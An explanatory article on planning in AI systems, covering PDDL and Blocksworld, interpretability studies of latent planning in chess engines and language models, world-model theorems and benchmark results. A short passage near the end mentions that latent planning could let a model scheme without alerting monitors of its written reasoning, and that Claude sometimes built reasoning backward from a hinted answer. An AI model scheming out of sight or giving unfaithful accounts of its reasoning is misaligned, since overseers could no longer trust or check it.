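# Planning and strategy in AI systems, and how training data shapes their decisions

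## What planning means and how language models come to act

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. For decades, specialised programs did this work. A person described the problem in a formal language, and a search algorithm looked for a solution. Developers instead trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text, and the models produced plans such as itineraries, project schedules and instructions for repairing a bicycle. Developers have since connected these models to software tools, so a model can now act on the plans it writes.

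Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether any of this counts as planning. Early results were poor. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model tested, would run without error and reach the goal. On a harder set of problems, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than the prize-winning specialised programs did. A second dispute is about where this ability comes from. A model's decisions draw on the text it learned from, which contains sound advice, outdated advice and falsehoods, so it is hard to assess how well a model plans without also considering what its developers trained it on.

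### A package from Paris to London

A small delivery problem from Corrêa and colleagues illustrates most of the basic terms. A package sits in Paris beside an empty truck and must reach London. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the truck and package are and whether the package is aboard. An *action* turns one state into another and is possible only under certain conditions. Driving to London requires a truck in a city with a connection to London, and afterwards the truck and anything it carries are in London. The *goal* is a condition on the final state. Here the package must be in London, but the truck can be anywhere. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, such as loading the package, driving to London and unloading it. A *planner* is the algorithm that finds a plan.

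Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, then the starting state and the goal. This lets a simple program check any proposed plan. The program applies the actions one at a time, stops if an action's conditions aren't met, and tests whether the goal holds at the end.

A plan with three actions is easy to make. But if ten actions are available at every step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, and goals can also interfere with each other, as when a second package fills the space that the first one needed. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge of the domain (what the actions do, and the standard recipes for common jobs) from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a sequence that still works when the parts interact. A planner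 needs both. A "wedding plan" can contain plenty of domain knowledge without being assembled into a workable sequence, and a reader who doesn't have to carry it out may not notice.

A planner also has to predict what each action will do. A PDDL file lists each action's effects. Without PDDL, the planner needs what Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs AMI Labs, calls a world model, which takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarises a lecture in which he explained that a program with such a model can try out sequences of actions in advance and choose the one that ends well.

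Now suppose the truck is due for a service that would take a day. The driver skips it, the package arrives on time, and anyone who checks that evening will count the plan a success. Three weeks later the engine may fail with forty packages on board, though skipping a service often causes no trouble. Skipping the service in Paris risked a breakdown weeks later, and the goal of getting one package to London gave the driver no reason to consider that risk.

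A haulage firm with a rival on the same route cannot settle all its actions for the year in January, because its best move in March depends on what the rival did in February. If the firm cuts its prices, the rival may match the cut, or it may keep its prices and promise faster delivery. The firm needs a *strategy*: a way of choosing actions that takes account of uncertainty, delayed effects and what others will do, and that changes when they change. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests for this by having an AI system run a simulated software company for 500 days. Competitors quickly catch up with product improvements that serve all customers, but improvements for one particular group are harder to copy. The system has to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations, complaints and posts on simulated social media.

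*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system uses the abilities it has in pursuit of a given goal. For example, a driver who can load, drive and unload, and who has orders to get the package to London, may still leave it in Calais. The driver has the necessary skills but doesn't fully use them to complete the delivery. Measuring goal-directedness therefore means comparing what a system did with what it could have done, so a clumsy system can score higher than a very able one.

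### Three meanings of "long-term"

The *horizon* of a task is how far ahead it reaches, and writers on AI use the word for three quantities. Some count steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the longest valid plan in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, with 1,729 steps for a problem about scheduling lifts. Others count human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" to mean how long people take to do tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. This measures the task's size, and the agent may finish much sooner than a person would. Still others mean the delay before an action's consequences appear.

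These can easily vary independently. The lift plan has very many steps, but each takes effect at once and exactly as the formal description specifies. Setting a price for the coming year is one step and may take a manager ten minutes, but customers who resent the price may take months to leave. A mathematical proof may take a person weeks, but a proof checker can check it in moments.

A claim that a system "can handle long-term tasks" means little unless we know which quantity "long-term" refers to. In the simulated company, Chen and colleagues found that most of the systems wrote valid commands and database queries, which give feedback within seconds, but failed to maintain a coherent strategy and often went bankrupt.

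### From predicting text to taking actions

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given the words "the truck drove from Paris to", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

Generating text one token at a time does not rule out looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain why in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole answer equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Any way of producing text, including a perfect planner's, can therefore be expressed as next-token prediction. This does not show that training will produce such a predictor.

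The first and by far the largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the network reads a huge body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next more probable. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, put the training text at ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. After pretraining alone, a model continues documents. It may well answer a question with another question, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

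*Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of examples of what the developers want, such as questions with good answers. OpenAI, for instance, paid contractors to write school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Producing such examples is expensive, and fine-tuning on them can teach a model only what somebody has already written down.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries a task several times, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. People may do the scoring, or a program can do it for verifiable tasks, such as code that must pass tests or sums with a known result. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to make its model R1. The model wrote several attempts at each question, a program checked only the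 final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. They also point out that the vocabulary of planning fits this process exactly, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

R1 is a *reasoning model*, a language model whose training leads it to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Writing out the working lets the model propose an approach, find a fault in it and start again before answering. Researchers disagree about whether the written working shows how the model reached its answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that it isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that one can delete a lot of it without harm.

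A model's parameters no longer change in ordinary use, so it has two sources of information: what it learned from its training data and what is in its *context window*, the text that the network can take in at one time. The training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the *knowledge cutoff*, so anything newer has to be in the context window. If French dockers went on strike this morning, a model planning the delivery to London will send the truck to a closed port unless someone gives it the news or it can look the news up.

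A language model on its own produces only text, so it needs tools to act. An *agent* is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes into the context window, and the model writes its next request. The software that provides the loop, the tools and any memory is called the *scaffold*. In the simulated company, the scaffold provides 34 tools, including ones for setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large customers, and also runs any programs the model writes.

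Scaffolds make it harder to say which part of a system is doing the planning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning specialist at Arizona State University and the senior figure behind several of the papers above, told Quanta Magazine that one clear reason the best systems succeed is the conventional software around them, which guides and checks their output. LeCun makes a similar distinction in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He accepts that some systems search by having a language model produce many candidates while a second network rates them, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. Two people may thus agree on all the facts but give opposite answers because one is asking whether "language models" can plan and the other whether "AI systems" can.

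### Four sceptical claims

The case against planning by language models is really several cases, which different people have made at different times and in part revised.

LeCun's best-known argument is that errors compound. In a March 2024 lecture, he assumed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 200-token answer is correct about 13% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. By 2026 he was emphasizing other objections. At Brown University in April, he said that almost none of the current agents can predict the outcome of their own actions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*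 (2026) that, in Seoul in October, he granted that language models do very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that the physical world is far less predictable.

Kambhampati claims that language models retrieve plans instead of making them. Writing in Communications of the ACM in 2023, he called what they do "a form of universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they piece together answers from remembered material resembling the question. A year later, he and his colleagues wrote that such models cannot plan by themselves. He has since softened his position. In 2025, he and colleagues accepted that reasoning models were a clear step up and described them as "better generators", whose training gradually compiles reasoning into retrieval. In July 2026, he placed what they do "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though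 closer to pattern matching.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the training objective. If five roads leave Paris, none of them branches, and only one ends in London, the only real decision is which road to take, and the easy way to make it is to trace the map backwards from London. But during training, a model asked for the route sees the correct first town before it has to predict the second, and from then on it can read each next town off the map. It learns to follow a road it is already on, and loses most of the signal that should have taught it to choose the road. LeCun's formula, by contrast, assumes a model that is nearly always right about the next token. Software that catches errors and backs up might correct such a model, but here there is no accurate predictor to correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan limit their claim to tasks that require working out a later token before an earlier one,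 and they suggest training models to predict several tokens ahead at once as a remedy.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and another Turing Award winner, argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that language models have no goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton replied that prediction does not change the world, so it cannot be a goal, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say or do. When Patel brought up models that win medals in mathematics, Sutton conceded that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof", and that they are in some way given it. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for code that passes its tests would seem to have a goal too, though Sutton did not go that far. He likened mathematics to standard planning, where the consequences of a move follow from the rules,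 and distinguished it from the empirical world, where a system has to learn the consequences by acting.

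## Planning inside the network before the words appear

A model that writes one token at a time can still choose a later word in advance, because it can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's *activations*, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The model can therefore use what it computed at the end of one line of a poem while writing the next. If that computation included a choice of rhyme, the model could write the next line to lead up to it, and readers would not see the choice until the last word appeared.

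Kambhampati and colleagues object that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this objection also applies to planning inside the network. They reply that people plan their speech a few words ahead with limited resources, and that rhyming doesn't require much more.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for *latent planning*. The network must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word or idea, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the network to write a lead-up that fits, which they call backward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, a model can choose "an" to fit "accountant" only if it already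 represents "accountant". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" would probably come next whatever the capital was.

### Reading a representation and changing it

The easiest way to look for a plan is with a *probe*, a small separate program that researchers train to predict something, such as the last word of the next line, from the network's activations. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations carry that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model has nothing to plan. Because a probe learns from examples, it may also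 learn to compute the answer from other information in the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists this among the rival explanations for such signals and notes that it can occur alongside look-ahead.

An *intervention* changes a network's activations and then lets the network continue running. Researchers can delete a representation, strengthen it, or use activation patching, which pastes in activations from a run on a different text. If replacing one rhyme's representation with another's makes the line end in the second rhyme, the representation was a cause of the ending. To show backward planning, the middle of the line must also change to suit the new ending.

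### Look-ahead in networks that play games

Researchers tried these methods early on in board games, since the rules are fixed and a computer can work out the best moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The internal board represents the current position, but a planner also needs to represent positions that haven't arisen yet.

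Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found such representations in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine uses ordinary software to search through sequences of moves. The researchers studied only its neural network, which takes in a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move. Without the search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Because a good player can often find a move without looking ahead, the researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not.

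In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers mate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of that move before any piece has moved. Across the puzzles, patching the activations for the later move's square cut the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13% probability. For squares with no such role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged the equivalent of a drop from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting one number in that head, out of some 1.5 million attention values in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. A probe could predict the later move 92% of the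 time, but without the interventions this would have been weak evidence that the network looks ahead.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined the same network's look-ahead up to seven moves and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play. Look-ahead does not guarantee the right move, however, because learned priors can override it, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that researchers have also probed for look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved again, so short-sighted play soon fails.

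### The rhyming experiment

Language models learn from text rather than from won and lost games, so the chess results did not show whether they also look ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

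The model could have written the verse word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore replaced part of the network with a trained substitute made of 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many features correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit".

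At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the line.

Because this tracing relied on the substitute model, the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" there, taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme. Steering towards "green" at any other token had no effect on the last word.

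The middle of the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit" through features for comparisons. Without the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. So Haiku met both conditions on this couplet.

The researchers repeated the test on a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for instance, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They say their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because Anthropic keeps the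 model's parameters private.

### The same task in other models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme is as good as Haiku's, but the researchers found no sign of a plan. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to") combined to select it. Since a model can evidently rhyme without planning, one can't infer planning from a good couplet.

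The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which the model had to select by writing a "1" late in the line. A feature for this "1" was already active while the model was predicting a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. On similar tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched from planning to improvising from one token to the next.

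Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about the accountant, the two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Smaller models can get the grammar wrong even when they have the right answer. On a parallel task, they computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Deleting the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

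Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Steering it towards a different rhyme worked about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But steering did not make the words leading up to the rhyme suit the new rhyme any better. The model mostly began the second line with little planning, then took the rhyme sound from the first line near the end. In a few lines it did plan a short way ahead, for phrases such as "in the night".

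Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that its benefits come late. Following Bachmann and Nagarajan, they add that a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from its training text, so learning to plan ahead helps it less.

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, found planning in all 23 open models they tested, though it was weaker in the small ones. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen-3 models. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. The prompt no longer called for a rhyme, yet the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models favoured that rhyme about as strongly.

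The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether the words leading up to a rhyme make that rhyme more likely at all. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether those words make it more likely than another lead-up does, while the steering was still pushing the model towards that rhyme. The models probably have a weak tendency to write towards a rhyme, which could pass the first test and fail the second.

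In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where 14 models hold information about the rhyme. The location matters because patching the last word of the first line, say from "fright" to "fear", would change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan ahead, since it would look back at the end of the line and find a different word. A line break has no sound of its own, so if patching it changes the rhyme, the network must have moved the information there in preparation. For four of the models, the table gives the share of couplets that switched to the new rhyme.

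| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. About halfway through its 62 layers, control over the rhyme passes from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads account for roughly 90% of the effect. Probes also detected the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, so someone using only probes would have wrongly concluded that those models were using a plan.

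Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the patching, and they concede that a representation might influence the text only when someone inserts it. Still, Maar and colleagues got a matching result with a different method. When they steered the models at the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B. Size alone can't explain this pattern, since Llama-3.1-70B is by far the largest model in the table.

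### How far ahead models look

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. Other tasks require planning more or less far ahead. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on several tasks and measured how much information a model's computation before it starts to write contains about its state at each later token. On an artificial grammar, where what may come next depends mostly on local rules, this measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. It stayed high when the task was to find a path through a random network of points. For short paths, it was even higher for the second point than for the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the destination.

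Bachmann and Nagarajan thought next-token training would discourage working backwards. Their proposed remedy, training models to predict several tokens at once, raised accuracy here from 60% to 85% on longer paths but lowered it from 92% to 88% on short ones. The models' early computation also held more information about a second correct path, which they did not take, than about a decoy path, by a ratio of about 7.6 to 1 for short paths and 1.45 to 1 for longer ones. All of these measurements are correlations and share the weakness of probes.

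Signs of planning are weaker at the scale of paragraphs. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second. Their best attempts resembled the real paragraph about as closely as a continuation generated from its first five tokens did. In Gemma-2-9B, similarity to the next paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 just before the break and 0.48 at it, so the model seems to switch to the next topic only at the break.

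Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested for planning further ahead, at the level of story events. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and sorted the events by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes predicted the kind of event better than base rates would for at least four events ahead. But readers can often guess the next kind of event from the text so far, so the researchers also trained predictors on that text alone. The probes reliably beat these predictors only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight may therefore be what an attentive reader could infer from the text.

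### What competence implies about a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved, without examining a network's internals, that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, in roughly LeCun's sense of the term.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.5 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time.

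The proof turns the agent's choices into measurements. Suppose a ferry sails with some fixed probability each day, and a driver may choose between two goals: to find it running on at most 30 of the next 100 attempts, or on more than 30. A competent driver goes for the likelier one. Repeat the offer with 31, 32 and so on, and the point at which the choice flips reveals roughly how often the ferry sails. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the estimate is at most

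√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When an event has an even chance of happening, the probability estimated from an agent with δ = 0.5 that handles goals of 101 sub-goals is off by at most 0.1. Longer goals shrink the error, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For rare events, however, the error can still be large relative to the probability. If a breakdown has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the same agent's error could reach 0.02, twice the probability itself. The result also does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

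*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent sees only in part, though not to extreme cases such as a world in which every state looks the same. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), however, shows that where an agent falls short of the required competence, a different world model can fit its behaviour just as well.

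None of this shows that any given language model has a world model. One would first have to show that the model is competent enough, by the proof's standard, at every goal the proof uses, and a single goal at which it always fails breaks the guarantee. Richens and colleagues regard such gaps as realistic. In their own experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which is encouraging, but businesses and software projects have far more states and change over time. The theorem also proves only that an agent's behaviour encodes the information, and the agent might never use it to plan.

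LeCun says almost no current agents can predict what their actions will do. In worlds that fit the assumptions, an agent that can't do this can't be competent across a wide range of long goals, so finding an agent that is that competent would show he is wrong about that agent.

### From a few words to several days

The couplet shows that a network trained to predict the next token can look more than one token ahead. It is much weaker evidence that such a network can plan a week's work. Haiku's plan was a single word, the rhyme had narrowed the options before the line began, and nothing could go wrong between the line break and the word "rabbit". A plan for a week has many actions that depend on each other, and some of them will probably fail early in the week.

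The models in these studies also seem to learn look-ahead separately for each task, so short plans don't simply add up to long ones. Hanna and Ameisen found one mechanism for choosing "a" or "an" and another for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that rhymes and answers to questions use different attention heads. A model might therefore predict its upcoming nouns perfectly but have no comparable mechanism for working out a ferry timetable.

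Language models may still be able to plan days ahead even though their latent plans have a short reach, because an agent can write its plan down and read it back from the context window. These experiments also don't establish a limit for the strongest models of late 2026, since they used Haiku and open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

Planning that a model doesn't write down could still matter over long tasks. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model with strong latent planning could scheme without alerting people who monitor its written reasoning, though they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3. Written reasoning can already be misleading on a small scale. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard mathematics problem, it sometimes started from the hinted answer and found steps that would lead to it.

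## Finding a plan: formal planning problems

A written plan for a PDDL problem is far easier to check than a plan inside a network, which takes delicate experiments to detect. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the kinds of fact and the actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain file for parcel delivery can therefore be reused for thousands of delivery problems.

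### A problem with three blocks

Researchers usually start with Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. Five kinds of fact describe any state: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing is on it and the hand isn't holding it), the hand is holding a block, or the hand is empty. Four actions change these facts. The accompanying table follows the standard encoding, as does *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026).

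| Action | What must hold first | What becomes true | What stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x | x is clear; x is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear |
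| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty |

In PDDL, the action of stacking looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, which a planner fills with particular blocks, and "not" marks the facts that stop being true.

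Suppose that block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. B and C are clear, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers know this problem as the Sussman anomaly, because nobody can solve it by finishing one half of the goal and then the other. If the hand gets A onto B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, it buries A under both of them. A good plan switches between the two halves:

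| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A and B are clear on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are clear on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B; A and C are clear on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C; A and B are clear; the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A; B is on C and clear |
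| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B and B is on C, as the goal requires |

No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

### How programs check plans and find them

A validator, such as the widely used program VAL, works through a plan much as the table does. It treats a state *s* as a set of facts. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts that it adds, add(*a*), and a set that it deletes, del(*a*). The action is possible if every fact in pre(*a*) is in *s*, and the next state is then

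(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the added ones. If a plan for the three blocks began with "pick up A", the validator would stop at once, because "A is clear" is not in the initial state. One pass through the plan settles the matter, even for a plan with a thousand steps. But the verdict covers only the world in the files. If the domain file omits the rule that trucks need fuel, a valid plan may leave a real truck stranded.

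Finding a plan is much harder. The simplest method, breadth-first search, tries every possible action from the initial state, then every action from each resulting state, and continues until some state satisfies the goal. With the three blocks, two actions are possible at the start (unstacking C and picking up B), and the problem has only 22 states, but ten blocks can be arranged in almost 59 million ways.

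Practical planners therefore use an estimate, called a heuristic, of how far each state is from the goal, and explore the promising states first. A common heuristic comes from assuming that actions never make anything false. Under this assumption the three-block problem takes five actions, close to the true six. It saves an action because the hand still counts as empty after lifting C and never has to put C down. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared a heuristic of this type with the true length of the shortest plan on small problems from three domains. The rank correlation averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean that the heuristic ordered the problems perfectly from shortest to longest. The correlation was 0.40 for a neural network they had built for the same job.

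LAMA, the planner used in most of the comparisons below, also looks for *landmarks*, facts that must hold at some point in every plan. In this example, "A is clear" is a landmark. LAMA accepts any valid plan it finds, which researchers call *satisficing* planning. Some other planners guarantee the shortest plan, but they usually take much longer.

### The retrieval argument

If Kambhampati's retrieval argument is right, a language model does none of this when it writes a plan, and the web contains plenty of solved Blocksworld problems for it to draw on. GPT-4 did somewhat better on Blocksworld than its predecessors. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) gave two possible explanations, that GPT-4 had begun to plan or that it had more text to retrieve from.

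His group separated the two by making retrieval harder, replacing the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings while keeping the logic the same. A classical planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so it handles the renamed task just as it does the original, but a model that relies on remembered text about blocks and tables should fail.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard test. It gave models 600 Blocksworld problems, along with the rules in plain English and one solved example. GPT-4 solved 34.3%, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8%. Results on some of the easier exercises in the same collection fit the retrieval account rather well. GPT-4 succeeded 76.8% of the time when the new problem differed from the solved example only in the order of the goal's parts, so that copying the example was enough. It succeeded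 31.8% of the time when it had to say what state a sequence of actions would lead to.

Models did far worse when the problems were obfuscated with misleading names. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, collected scores for ten models on problems with three to five blocks. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with ordinary names, and no model reached 5% with misleading ones. Without a solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with ordinary names and only one with misleading names.

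Failing the obfuscated test does not quite prove that the earlier successes came from retrieval, because people would also find it easier to track a red block on a table than a string of random letters. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the misleading words back to the ordinary ones, its score rose only to 10%. Models translate well, so a model that could solve the ordinary problems by reasoning should have gained much more.

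OpenAI's o1 was the first model to break the pattern. Valmeekam and his two co-authors tested an early version, o1-preview, on the same problems within about a week of its release. It solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names, and 37.3% with random strings, where earlier models had scored zero.

o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps, even with ordinary names. The researchers also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the rest. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. The classical planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each. The model took 40 seconds and cost 42 cents a problem.

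Kambhampati's group called o1 an "approximate reasoner", unlike earlier models, which they considered approximate retrievers. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), they still recommended using a separate program to check o1's plans.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Problems with five blocks are a poor test of later models. Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, so that the tasks were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. In Miconic, a lift carries up to 470 passengers to their floors. In Rovers, planetary vehicles collect samples and send back data, and in Childsnack, a kitchen makes sandwiches for up to 284 children, some with allergies. The other domains are Floortile, Sokoban, Spanner and Transport.

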